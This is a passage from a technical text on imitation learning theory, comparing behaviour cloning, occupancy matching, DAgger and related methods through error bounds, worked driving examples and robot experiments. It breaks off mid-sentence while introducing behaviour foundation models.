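An imitator's mistakes change the states in which it makes its later decisions, so a low error rate does not guarantee a small loss. Much depends on how hard the mistakes are to undo. Suppose the lane-keeping car earns one point for each step in its lane and has a 1% chance of a mistake at each of those steps. If a mistake costs one step, because the car is back in its lane by the next, the car loses about 1 point over 100 steps. If it can never return, the chance that it has left the lane by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and the expected loss is

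Σₜ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37 points

Longer runs give the car more chances to leave the lane and more points to lose when it does. If the car can't recover from a mistake and has a 0.1% chance of making one at each step, it loses an average of 4.9 points in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss, an effect called *compounding error*. As long as few runs fail, the average loss is about εT²/2, where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps.

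Swamy and colleagues analyse the problem with two small environments. In CLIFF, one wrong action takes the learner over an edge, into a state it can never leave. In LOOP, a wrong action can lead to a side state that never appears in the demonstrations. The expert would get back from there in one step, so the recoverability constant μ is 1, but a small μ helps only if the learner can find out how to recover. A learner with only the demonstrations has no example of the way back and may go on making errors until the run ends, so a cloned policy can lose about as much in LOOP as in CLIFF.

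### Worst-case losses for three kinds of matching

Reward matching, off-policy value matching and on-policy value matching each leave some mismatch after training. Let ε be the average mismatch per step for the function in the method's set that makes it largest, with the functions rescaled to a similar range. Swamy and colleagues prove the following bounds on the imitation gap, up to constant factors.

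| What the method matches | The gap is never larger than | In some environment it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards (GAIL) | εT | εT |
| Action values, off-policy (behaviour cloning) | εT² | εT² |
| Action values, on-policy (DAgger) | εμT | εT |

These methods are based on three exact expansions of the gap, which give the upper bounds. With rewards, the gap is a sum of T differences in average reward, each about ε on average, so the total is about εT. With off-policy values, the gap is a sum of T differences in action value, and one wrong action can lose up to T points if the learner never recovers. A rescaled mismatch of ε can therefore lose up to εT points per step, or εT² in total. With on-policy values, the expert takes over after each action, so a wrong action loses at most μ points and the total is up to εμT.

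CLIFF shows that the first two bounds can't be improved. A learner that steps over the edge at the start with probability ε and otherwise copies the expert has an average reward mismatch of ε, because every step after a fall also differs from the expert's. It loses about εT points. An off-policy method compares actions only in states the expert visited, so it counts this mistake at only one of the T steps. A learner trained this way could step over the edge with probability εT and still have an average mismatch of ε, but it would lose about εT² points. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the reward-matching learner falls in 0.1% of runs and loses 0.1 points on average, while the off-policy learner falls in 10% of runs and loses 10 points on average.

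So ε does not measure the same thing in each row. A policy that falls in 10% of runs has an off-policy mismatch of 0.001 and a reward mismatch of 0.1. Reward matching has the better bound because its objective includes the full damage, but the optimiser still has to remove it. Swamy and colleagues prove that when mistakes are permanent, a learner that disagrees with the expert at a fixed rate κ can lose on the order of κT² points, however it was trained. To keep the loss linear in T, the learner has to make mistakes at a lower rate as runs get longer.

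Their experiments did not come close to this worst case. AdRIL, a reward matcher that calculates its discriminator directly from stored runs instead of training a network, did better than GAIL in every environment. On a simulated running robot, it also needed far less data than behaviour cloning. But with enough demonstrations, cloning also recovered the best policy, which they take as a sign of little distribution shift.

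### Counting spoiled runs instead of wrong steps

The εT² bound is a large part of the case against behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenge that case by analysing how the loss depends on the number of demonstrations, n, instead of ε. They assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. They show that the loss of ordinary log-loss cloning grows only linearly with T when the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

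Their proof is about η, the probability that the learner deviates from the expert anywhere in a run. A run without a deviation is one the expert could have produced, and a run with one loses at most T points, so

imitation gap ≤ T · η

The proof can count deviations in either the expert's states or the learner's, because the two runs are indistinguishable until the first deviation. The bound already allows for the loss of every point, so it covers any later errors. The proof therefore avoids the usual amplification of error when it moves from the expert's states to the learner's.

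It remains to show that training makes η small. Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole trajectories,

Hel²(p, q) = Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²

and prove that η is at most four times this distance. Minimising the log loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of the expert's sequence law, and standard results limit the Hellinger error of such estimates. If the learner chooses among |Π| policies, then with probability at least 95%,

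imitation gap ≤ 8T · log(40·|Π|) / n

With 1,000 candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 8.5 points in runs of 100 steps and 17 points in runs of 200. Using the square of the distance is essential to this bound. A similar inequality is almost trivial to prove with total variation, but the error would shrink only like 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

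The length of the run drops out of η because the chance that demonstrations rule out a policy depends on the fraction of runs in which it would deviate from the expert. Suppose a deterministic candidate policy would deviate in 10% of runs. The probability that it agrees with the expert at every step of 50 demonstrations is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, however long the demonstrations are.

The two results are compatible because they hold different quantities fixed. If the average error per step is ε, η can be as large as εT, and T · εT = εT² is the old quadratic bound. The table shows how doubling the length of the run affects the car whose mistakes are permanent.

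| What stays fixed | Steps | Error per step | Chance of deviating in a run | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.10% | 9.5% | 4.9 |
| Error per step | 200 | 0.10% | 18.1% | 18.8 |
| Chance of deviating | 200 | 0.05% | 9.5% | 9.7 |

The last row applies when sampling is the only source of error. Longer demonstrations contain more decisions, so the same number of demonstrations determines the policy more precisely and the error per step falls. If the error per step has another cause that more decisions don't remove, the middle row applies.

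The same distinction explains why the log loss appears to tolerate imperfect training. Foster and colleagues show that an excess log loss of e per run adds only about eT points, whereas an excess classification error of e can add eT². But they total the log loss over the run and average the classification error over steps. An excess log loss of e per step is eT per run, so it can also add about eT² points.

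Querying the expert can't in general improve on the linear rate. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses at least order T/n points, even when μ is 1 and the method can query the expert.

### Tests with runs of different lengths

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider, with runs of 50 to 500 steps. Each clone had the same network architecture as its expert but started from new random weights. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert always scored about 1, so a loss that grew linearly with run length in raw points would appear constant.

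For a given number of demonstrations, the loss on Walker2d hardly changed with the length of the run. On BeamRider it fell slightly, likely because longer demonstrations contain more data. These are favourable cases, since neither task becomes more complicated as it gets longer.

Two other tasks do become harder as they get longer. When a small language model had to close a series of open brackets in the correct order, the loss clearly rose with the length of the answer. The loss rose only slightly with length in a task where a car had to avoid obstacles on a grid. The expert networks' weights also grew with length in both tasks, much more so for the brackets. Foster and colleagues use the size of the weights as a rough measure of how complicated the expert's policy is, and the growth fits their theory, in which a more complicated expert requires a larger policy class.

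They also found that the Hellinger distance predicted performance during training on Walker2d, whether they trained with the log loss or squared error. With squared error, some policies had nearly the same validation loss but quite different rewards. Prediction error was a similarly poor guide to how well comma.ai's driving policies performed.

### Where faster growth survives

The loss still grows quadratically with T if the policy has separate parameters for each step. Then n demonstrations give each step's policy only n examples, regardless of T. The chance of a mistake is of order 1/n at each step and T/n over the whole run, so the loss is of order T²/n. Foster and colleagues show that a log-loss version of DAgger reduces this to μT/n. Earlier proofs that interactive methods scale better with the horizon mostly concern policies with separate parameters for each step, but in practice nearly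 all imitation learners use one network for every step.

When the expert acts at random, the learner needs more recordings as the difference in points between the choices grows. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads with equal probability at the start, and one road is worth T points and the other nothing. With n recordings, the learner's estimate of how often the driver takes each road is typically off by 0.5/√n. Limiting the typical error in expected score to 1 point takes 2,500 recordings when T = 100 and 10,000 when T = 200. Querying the driver doesn't help, because each answer is another random choice.

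In general, Foster and colleagues' bound for random experts is of order

√(σ² · log|Π| / n) + T · log n · log|Π| / n

where σ² adds up, over the steps, the average squared difference between the value of the action the expert happens to choose and the average value of its options. In the worst case σ² is of order T², and they prove that no method can then avoid needing order T² demonstrations for a fixed loss. If no single choice changes the outcome by more than a constant, σ² grows only like T and so does the number of demonstrations. If the two roads are equally good, σ² is zero, so random choices are costly to copy only when they affect the reward.

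*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) covers noisy expert feedback. Its guarantee for an interactive method called NAIL includes a term of order T · log|Π| / n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Under an extra condition, another procedure removes the factor of T, but its bound grows with |Π| instead of log|Π|. For 1,000 policies, that means a factor of 1,000 instead of about 7.

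Misspecification, where the learner cannot represent the expert, may matter more in practice. In partially observed tasks, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the loss from cloning depended strongly on the horizon, even after adjusting for action-prediction error, while DAgger's loss depended on it less. The paper contrasts this with Foster and colleagues' tests, where the clones could represent their experts, and suggests that misspecification is the more fundamental cause. This makes sense, because extra data cannot remove an error that comes from the policy class. The error per step then stays roughly constant as runs get longer, and the loss can grow quadratically.

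Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to the length of the run. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first decision is random and very complicated, but a bad first decision is easy to correct. DAgger learns the task from a few runs, whereas offline methods that choose from the same policies need more demonstrations as the first decision gets more complicated. In another example, a learner can find out almost at once which of two possible experts it is copying by deliberately visiting a state that the expert never visits, but standard DAgger does not look for such states.

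### When actions are continuous

Counting deviations works for discrete actions, such as moves in a game or words in a text, but not for steering angles, because a learner almost never reproduces an angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* gives an example in which a learner sees n exact samples of a function whose slope is at most 1. The learner can predict the function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case its chance of predicting a value exactly is zero. Then η is 1, and Foster and colleagues' bound doesn't rule out losing every point. The bound therefore can't explain their good result on Walker2d, which has continuous actions.

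For continuous actions, the effect of small errors depends on whether they shrink or grow over the run. The paper constructs problems in which running the learner for T steps multiplies the smallest achievable error on the expert's states by about 1.05ᵀ, up to a limit, which is a factor of about 130 for 100 steps. In these problems, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable both with the expert in control and with no control.

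The construction uses two possible systems, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not copy the expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well enough on the recorded states destabilises one of the two systems.

In a simulation of such a system, a policy that sends no commands initially made larger errors than the learned policies, but its errors did not accumulate, and it ended up outperforming all of them. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning and to any adversarial method that cannot interact with the environment, so it holds even for methods that match occupancy from recordings alone.

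The proof allows several exceptions. Cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path. This particular construction also need not apply to policies that are not smooth or that use memory. In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning. *Action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before using a new observation, helped further with chunks of 4 or 8.

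Action chunking seems to slow the growth of errors because the policy reacts less to its own recent errors. Chunking also leaves fewer decisions in which to make mistakes, which is a common explanation, but this seems to matter less. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can grow like 2ᵀ with ordinary cloning but only like (k + 1)^(T/k) with chunks of k actions. For T = 24 and k = 8, these factors are about 17 million and 729. A policy that decides at every step but uses only old observations has exactly the same reduction.

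These worst cases also matter less when data are plentiful. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied how many actions a robot carries out before it takes a new observation. With very little data, chunks of four actions worked best, as expected if errors compound. With moderate or large datasets, whether the expert's actions depended on memory mattered much more than compounding error.

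The robot's hardware controller also affects how errors grow. Many robots pass a commanded position to a controller that pulls the joint towards it with a set stiffness and damping. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) shows that random errors in the commands cause larger position errors when the controller is stiffer and smaller ones when it has more damping. The controller setting with the lowest validation loss may therefore not be the best one.

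### Copying corrections as well as actions

Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, limit the growth of errors by changing what the learner copies. Each recorded action becomes a small feedback rule,

u = ū + K · (x − x̄)

where x̄ and ū are the recorded state and action, and K determines how to correct a deviation. For the car in the TaSIL example, K = −1 makes the copied rule steer back towards the centre, even if the demonstration never left it.

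TaSIL needs the expert's derivatives, but Block and colleagues instead calculate correction rules from a model of the dynamics, using standard control methods around each demonstration. The dynamics model only has to be accurate near the recorded path. A generative model then learns to produce chunks of these rules from recent observations. The generative model can represent drivers who pass an obstacle on either side, and the method allows the expert to use memory.

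Stable corrections are not enough if a tiny change in position completely changes which rules the policy picks. Suppose the probability of each choice shifts by at most γ(r) when the observations change by r. Then, under the best pairing of expert and learner runs, the probability that they are more than r apart at any given step is at most

N · γ(r) + Σ (chance that the learner's rules differ from the expert's by more than r/c)

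where N is the number of chunks, the sum runs over the chunks, and c is a constant that depends on the stability of the corrections. With a fixed error per chunk, this bound grows linearly with the number of chunks.

To make γ small, Block and colleagues add random noise to the observations during training, which is common practice, and also add the same noise when the policy runs. If the policy uses a single observed state and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, a 1 cm change in position shifts the distribution of its choices by at most 5% in total variation. More noise lowers this bound but blurs the observations, so the designer has to balance the two.

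The guarantee covers the distribution of states and actions at each time step, so it brings the learner close to the expert's occupancy measure without adversarial training. It doesn't generally cover whole sequences. Near an obstacle, for example, the noise can make the learner switch from a path on the right to one on the left. The proportion of runs on each side stays about right, but the learner may combine parts of two demonstrations into a run that no expert would produce. To cover whole sequences, the theory requires an expert with limited memory and a further continuity condition.

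In tests on a simulated drone, a policy trained on one demonstration with corrections and plenty of noise did better on average than one trained on ten demonstrations with neither, although its results varied a lot. Without corrections, noise quickly made policies worse. The corrections contain extra information about the dynamics, so this is not a like-for-like comparison of data efficiency. The theory also applies only to smooth dynamics, which excludes many tasks where a robot touches objects.

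### What practice in the environment adds

An imitator trained by occupancy matching can learn the consequences of its errors by making them during training. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) analyses the algorithm MB-AIL, which alternates between searching for a reward under which the policies so far fall furthest short of the expert and fitting models of the dynamics to all its runs. It keeps every model that explains the runs nearly as well as the best one. For its next policy, it chooses the one with the highest predicted reward in any of these models, which encourages it to explore where the models disagree. The final imitator uses one of the policies from training, picked at random for each run.

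They cap the total reward of a run at 1. To bring the imitation gap below g, MB-AIL needs order

σ_E² · log N_R / g² + log N_R / g

demonstrations, where N_R measures the size of the set of possible rewards and σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any of them. The number of practice runs depends in a similar way on the set of possible dynamics. Neither number grows with T, apart from logarithms. The result is "horizon-free" because of the cap. If each step can earn a full point, a gap of g corresponds to gT points, which is the same linear growth that Foster and colleagues prove for cloning.

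Whether MB-AIL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning depends on whether the reward set or the policy set is simpler. For a deterministic expert in random dynamics, cloning needs order log|Π| / g demonstrations. If we ignore constants and set g = 0.01, the variance to 0.25 and log N_R = 5, MB-AIL needs about 13,000 demonstrations. Cloning needs 1,000 if log|Π| is 10, and 100,000 if it is 1,000. If only one reward is possible, MB-AIL needs no demonstrations.

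MB-AIL has a worse dependence on g than cloning because it compares total rewards, which vary with luck, while cloning needs only the driver's response at each position. Li and colleagues call this a fundamental difference between the two approaches. That seems too strong, because their own summary of earlier work includes an adversarial method for small, finite problems where the number of demonstrations needed grows only like 1/g when the expert is deterministic.

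A neural-network version of MB-AIL was also tested on three simulated robots, with 64 demonstrations for each. The table compares its average total reward over three training runs with that of OPT-AIL, an earlier adversarial method.

| Robot | Expert | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
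| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

All the adversarial methods did better than cloning, and on the humanoid only MB-AIL came close to the expert. Cloning reached 58% of the expert's score on Walker2d, the robot in Foster and colleagues' experiment. This is consistent with their result, since they measured whether the loss changes with the length of a run, and a constant loss can still be large.

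### When more demonstrations do not help

*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) reports a case where extra data made almost no difference. The data come from Klask, a table-top game in which two players move magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. The dataset has 27 minutes of human play recorded on a robotic version of the game and 5 million steps of simulated play by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Simulated episodes last at most 250 steps, or five seconds.

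Clones of the simulated expert were trained on 80,000, 250,000, 1 million and 5 million steps, with five training runs at each size. On held-out recordings, the clones predicted 44% of the variation in the expert's actions with the smallest dataset and 67% with the largest. But their goal difference stayed about 0.015 per episode worse than the expert's at every size, with overlapping confidence intervals. The clone trained on the most data touched the ball more often and reacted more.

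Sohm and colleagues interpret the plateau as compounding error. A clone trained on the human data shows this more directly, because its pegs drift to the edges of the board, where the human players' pegs rarely were. But if sampling error were the main problem, the loss should be much smaller with 60 times as much data, according to Foster and colleagues' theory. The clone was a small network with two layers of 64 units, so it may have been unable to represent the expert. Sohm and colleagues did not try other architectures at each size or isolate the effect of the opponent, whose actions change the states the learner meets in ways that ordinary compounding error does not include.

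The clone trained on 5 million steps also ran on the physical robot without further training. Against the same human opponent, it played the ball 31% less often than the expert policy. It also took longer to reach the ball again after losing it, with a 90th-percentile delay of 5.6 seconds, compared with 3.4 for the expert. Both differences are consistent with poor recovery from unfamiliar positions.

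GAIL did not solve the problem in simulation. It scored slightly more goals than cloning when each policy played a copy of itself (0.116 per episode compared with 0.102), and it outscored the clone when the two played each other. But it put its own peg in the goal more often, which ends the episode, and it mostly stayed passively near the centre. The discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball, but moving the peg from near the ball to far away changed its output only from about 0.52 to 0.50, so the learner got little extra reward for going after the ball.

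This is weak evidence against occupancy matching, because the learner and the expert had different speed limits. GAIL could command speeds of up to 1 metre per second in each direction, five times the expert's limit, and it used its maximum on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator may have distinguished the learner from the expert by speed alone. Sohm and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a fundamental limitation of GAIL.

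## Unseen states, few demonstrations and experts that cannot be copied exactly

The cloning loss doesn't favour any action in a state that is missing from the demonstrations. An occupancy-matching loss can, because the action affects which states come next, and the learner can compare those with the states the expert visited. With few demonstrations, most states may be missing, so occupancy matching could help a great deal, depending mainly on what a wrong action leads to.

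### Learning an action from what follows it

*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. In driving terms, a car makes two steering decisions. Before each decision, it is on the left side of its lane, on the right side, or in a ditch. It starts on the left or the right with equal probability. The correct command earns one point and leaves the car on either side with equal probability. The wrong command earns nothing and puts the car in the ditch, where it stays and earns nothing more. The expert always steers correctly. There are two demonstrations, and the car starts on the left in both. At the second decision, it is on the left in one demonstration and on the right in the other.

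No demonstration starts on the right. The learner has a separate policy for each step, so the example from step 2 doesn't help with step 1, and a cloner that starts on the right chooses between the two commands at random. It starts there in half of its runs, chooses wrongly in half of those, and then loses both points. Its imitation gap is 0.5 · 0.5 · 2 = 0.5.

The occupancy matcher adds up the absolute differences between its own frequencies and the recorded ones, step by step. Let β be the probability that it steers correctly when it starts on the right. At step 1 the mismatch is 1 whatever β is, because the learner starts on the right half the time and the recordings never do. At step 2 the learner is on each side of the lane with probability 0.25(1 + β) and in the ditch with probability 0.5(1 − β), so the mismatch is

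2 · |0.25(1 + β) − 0.5| + 0.5(1 − β) = 1 − β

The total is 2 − β, which is smallest at β = 1. The matcher learns to steer correctly in a situation it has no example of, and its gap is zero.

It can do this only because it has a model of the dynamics, which predicts that the wrong command leads to the ditch. Xu and colleagues assume that this model is exact, and expect similar results if the learner can instead estimate its own state visits accurately by practising. The cloner has no such model, so the comparison partly measures the effect of having more information.

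The matcher has no such help with the last decision, because nothing follows it. If both demonstrations had ended on the left, the matcher would still have learned the first decision, but either command on the right at step 2 would have given the same mismatch, so the matcher could have lost up to half a point on average.

Xu and colleagues prove that longer tasks work the same way if they have a similar structure. Every state is good or bad. In a good state, the expert's action earns a point and can lead to any good state, while every other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state. No action leads out of a bad state. Under these conditions, even with one demonstration, any policy that minimises the total mismatch takes the expert's action in every good state at every step except the last. The whole gap comes from the last step, and it is at most of order

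min{1, √(|S| / n)}

where |S| is the number of states and n the number of demonstrations. The matcher therefore loses no more than about one point, however long the run is.

The proof works backwards from the end of the run. Suppose the learner is in some good state a fraction d of the time at a given step, the recordings put the expert there a fraction d̂ of the time, and the learner takes the expert's action with probability p. That state adds

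|d · p − d̂| + d · (1 − p)

to the mismatch. If d is smaller than d̂, the sum falls steadily as p rises. If d is larger, it stops falling once d · p reaches d̂, and every p from there to 1 gives the same result. In an unseen state d̂ is zero, so every p is equally good. The mismatch at that step never favours a wrong action, but it can leave a tie. The later steps break the tie, because a wrong action moves probability into bad states that the expert never visits. Xu and colleagues call this a stage-coupled analysis.

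Earlier proofs bounded the matcher's loss relative to the expert by twice the error in the estimate of the expert's occupancy, summed over all steps. In a simulated task with 19 good states, one bad state and 1,000 steps, that summed error was about 1,895 with one demonstration, so the bound exceeded the largest possible loss. The matcher lost 0.71 points, while cloning lost 998.9 with one demonstration and 997.6 with ten.

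Those results understate how well cloning works because they depend on a separate policy for each step. One demonstration of 1,000 steps almost certainly visits all 19 good states, so a cloner that used the same policy at every step would have an example of the correct action in each of them.

Tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, are a better guide to practice. A fall ends the run, much as the ditch does. The table gives the average gap over five experiments with a single demonstration. A negative gap means the learner outscored the expert.

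| Steps in a run | Behaviour cloning | Occupancy matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

Cloning performed well in runs of 100 steps, presumably because the robot had little time to fall. Matching performed far better in longer runs, with the benefit of practice in the simulator.

Cloning has the better guarantee even in the good-and-bad-state tasks once there are more than about |S| · T⁴ demonstrations. With 20 states and 100 steps, that threshold is two billion demonstrations.

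### Where the same objective does worse than cloning

The matcher's advantage disappears if actions don't affect which states come next. Suppose each state is a separate road. The car starts on one road and stays there whatever it does, and each correct command earns a point. A wrong command never leads to an unfamiliar state, so the problem splits into T independent decisions and later steps can't break any ties.

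Matching can then go wrong even on roads that appear in the demonstrations. In a second example from Xu and colleagues, the learner starts on one of two roads with equal probability and makes one steering decision. By chance, four of ten demonstrations start on the first road and six on the second. A learner that always steers correctly has a mismatch of |0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.2. A learner that steers wrongly on a fifth of its visits to the first road has correct-steering frequencies of 0.4 and 0.5 and a wrong-steering frequency of 0.1, so its mismatch is also 0.2. It loses 0.1 points on average, although all four demonstrations on that road show the correct command. A cloner would make no mistakes here, because it doesn't try to reproduce how often each road appears.

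In the worst case, the matcher's gap on such problems is of order min{T, T√(|S|/n)}, so it grows with the length of the run. Cloning makes mistakes only on roads that no demonstration covers, and the average chance of starting on one is less than |S|/n. With 20 roads and 500 demonstrations, |S|/n is 0.04 and its square root is 0.2. Cloning is therefore safer when actions have no lasting effect on the state.

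Xu and colleagues think such isolated states are rare in practice, and they are probably right about robots that can fall over. But many tasks include decisions that affect only the current reward, and matching gives little guidance about those.

### Recordings in the wrong proportions

Recordings can also systematically misrepresent how often the expert visits each state, which hurts cloning too. In the CLIFF environment with 100 steps, a cloner that falls at the start of 10% of runs has an average error of 0.1% and loses 10 points, the most the bound εT² allows. If the recordings contain only a tenth as many first decisions as they should, the measured error drops to 0.01% and the formula gives 1 point, but the actual loss is still 10. Seo and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a low cloning loss on skewed data does not guarantee good performance.

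Their method, DrilDICE, trains the learner for the worst proportions that the expert's true visits might plausibly have. The objective is

min over policies, max over d: Σ d(s) · loss(s) − α · D(d ‖ d_data)

where loss(s) measures the learner's disagreement with the expert in state s, D is a divergence and α sets the penalty for moving away from the recorded proportions. Without further limits, the maximisation could put too much weight on a few states where the learner does badly. DrilDICE therefore considers only distributions that satisfy the Bellman flow constraint. The expert's own distribution satisfies it, so the constraint removes implausible candidates without removing the right one.

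The solution is a weight for each recorded step, which increases with

loss(s) + γ · ν(s′) − ν(s)

Here s′ is the next state and ν is the Lagrange multiplier for the flow constraint. A step gets a large weight if the learner disagrees with the expert there, or if the step leads towards states where they disagree. DrilDICE then runs behaviour cloning on the weighted steps. It uses the same techniques as the density-ratio methods for occupancy matching, but it isn't designed to reproduce the recorded occupancy.

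Seo and colleagues first tested this in Four Rooms, a grid where the learner must walk from a start to a goal. They resampled the expert's data so that one room, or one of the four actions, made up 40% of it. The third room, for example, had originally made up only 8.9%. They also added one example of every state, so none was missing. The learner was a simple linear model that could not fit the expert everywhere, and the weights affected where it made mistakes.

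The table averages the results over the eight kinds of skew, each with 50 repetitions. A random policy scores 0 and the expert 100.

| Method | Average score | Average of the worst 25% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 89.7 | 59.9 |
| Distribution matching (DemoDICE) | 90.5 | 62.7 |
| Worst case over all distributions | 89.8 | 60.0 |
| Worst case within a set distance of the data | 89.9 | 60.5 |
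| Best case, with the flow constraint | 93.6 | 74.5 |
| DrilDICE | 94.3 | 77.3 |

Distribution matching barely improved on cloning, as expected when the target itself is skewed. Surprisingly, the best-case method, which Seo and colleagues included as a check, did nearly as well as DrilDICE, even though it has the opposite aim and favours states where the learner already agrees with the expert. Preparing for the worst case therefore can't explain most of the gain in Four Rooms.

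DrilDICE had a much clearer lead in tests on simulated walking and running robots. It had the highest average score in 17 of the 18 settings that changed the balance between typical and unusual states or actions, while the best-case method always scored below 20. But some of that difference came from the choice of divergence. On Hopper with recordings skewed in time, the best-case method with a different divergence beat the main version of DrilDICE in three of four settings.

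Reweighting also can't make up for a lack of examples. On the HalfCheetah robot, no method scored above 6 when the recordings came mostly from the middle or the end of runs, because there was too little data on how to get up to speed.

### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

A learner that can't copy the expert everywhere has to make some mistakes, and which mistakes it makes can matter more than how many. Suppose a human driver crosses a narrow bridge of 100 steps, earning one point per step. A wide road of the same length leads to the same place but earns only 0.9 points per step. The learner steers less precisely than the driver, so it has a 1% chance per step of falling off the bridge for good, but it makes no steering mistakes on the road. It would average about 63 points on the bridge and 90 on the road.

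Copying decisions one at a time favours the bridge, because the learner can agree with the expert at the junction and on 99% of the steps after it. Turning onto the wide road would only add another disagreement. Occupancy matching against every possible reward also favours the bridge, where about 63% of the learner's visits overlap with the expert's, compared with almost none on the wide road. The learner chooses the road only if the set of possible rewards is narrower. For example, if the set contains only the true reward, the learner's shortfall is 37 points on the bridge and 10 on the road. So when exact copying is impossible, the designer's choice of rewards can determine which policy counts as the best imitation.

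Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study this situation. It can arise because the expert sees more than the learner, as when a human driver recognises hand gestures at a junction, or because their bodies differ. They first show that it needn't require many more demonstrations. Their algorithm STILE takes a finite set of policies with known occupancies and picks the one closest to the expert's recorded occupancy, using the tests that best separate each pair of policies. With discounting, where 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of T,

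imitation gap ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · [6 · TV(ρ_E, ρ_best) + a term of order √(log|Π| / N)]

where ρ_best is the closest occupancy that any of the |Π| policies can achieve and N is the number of recorded steps. The loss grows only linearly with the effective length of a run. But 1,000 policies already make 499,500 pairs, and a neural network can represent far more policies than that.

Without further assumptions, no method avoids this kind of search. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a result by Jia and colleagues for tasks with two actions and T steps. For any C up to 2ᵀ, there is a set of C policies for which every algorithm may need on the order of C queries to the expert or a simulator. With 20 steps, that can be about a million queries. The result holds even if the expert reveals the exact value of each action and the learner knows the reward.

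Their way round this is a condition on the policies the learner can represent, called *reward-agnostic policy completeness*. An action's *advantage* is how many more points it earns than the current policy's usual choice, if the current policy makes all later decisions. The completeness error, Δ, is the largest value, over all current policies and all possible rewards, of

(average advantage of the best action) − (average advantage of the best policy the learner can represent)

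with both averages taken over the expert's states. The condition tolerates a learner that acts differently from the expert, provided that it can gain nearly as many points.

On the bridge, the best action is always to steer perfectly. The learner falls on 1% of steps, and each fall loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the bridge. That loss averages about 37 points over the possible positions, so Δ is at least 0.01 × 37 = 0.37.

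Their algorithm, GUITAR, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that starts its practice runs in useful places:

1. Adjust the reward slightly so that it better separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's.
2. Place the learner in states drawn from a chosen set of recordings.
3. Working backwards from the last step, find the policy that earns the most reward from those states.
4. Repeat, and keep the policy with the lowest validation error.

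Starting from recorded states spares the learner from searching for them. If those states are the expert's and there are unlimited demonstrations, then after m rounds

imitation gap ≤ T · Δ + T² · e + T · √(log N_R / m)

where e is the error of the policy search and N_R is the number of possible rewards. More practice reduces the last two terms, but the first remains. For the bridge it is at least 37 points, which is the actual loss there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues treat the condition as met if Δ stays below some constant as T grows. That is weaker than it sounds, because no learner can lose more than T points, and a Δ of 1 or more makes the bound useless.

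They also acknowledge that the completeness condition doesn't account for problems with a cliff, where no policy can recover from a fall. It remains open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty when the learner can't copy the expert.

The expert's states can also be poor places to practise. A robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never manage to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that adding starting states from other recordings, such as imperfect runs by the same robot, can help. The benefit shrinks as the largest ratio between how often the best achievable policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the recordings grows. If that policy spends 10% of its steps at a junction that makes up 2% of the recordings, the largest ratio is at least 5.

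GUITAR was tested on a four-legged robot in two versions of a maze. In one, a barrier blocked the expert's route, so the learner had to find another, and GUITAR was the only interactive method to solve it. In the other, a time limit kept the learner out of the second half of the maze, and GUITAR learned faster than a method that started from the expert's states. GUITAR also learned faster than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on robots whose limb lengths and joint ranges differed from the expert's. These robots could not start from the expert's states because their bodies did not fit them.

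GUITAR had a large advantage in these tests because its starting states came from the best policy the learner could achieve. A designer would not normally have recordings of that policy. The cloning baselines did badly, but they learned either from the expert alone or from a mixture of the expert and the best achievable policy. A clone of the best achievable policy alone would have been a more demanding comparison.

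### Several imitation principles in one pretrained model

Another way to handle unseen states is to restrict the learner to policies that already behave sensibly in them. Developers train a *behaviour foundation model* once for a given environment, on recordings of undirected exploration and without any task. This produces a family of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers, z. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) describes imitation with such a model as finding the z whose policy matches the expert.

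The best-known version, the forward-backward model, also predicts where each policy leads. Its *successor measure*, M, is the discounted time that policy z will spend in each state s′ after taking action a in state s. The model approximates it as

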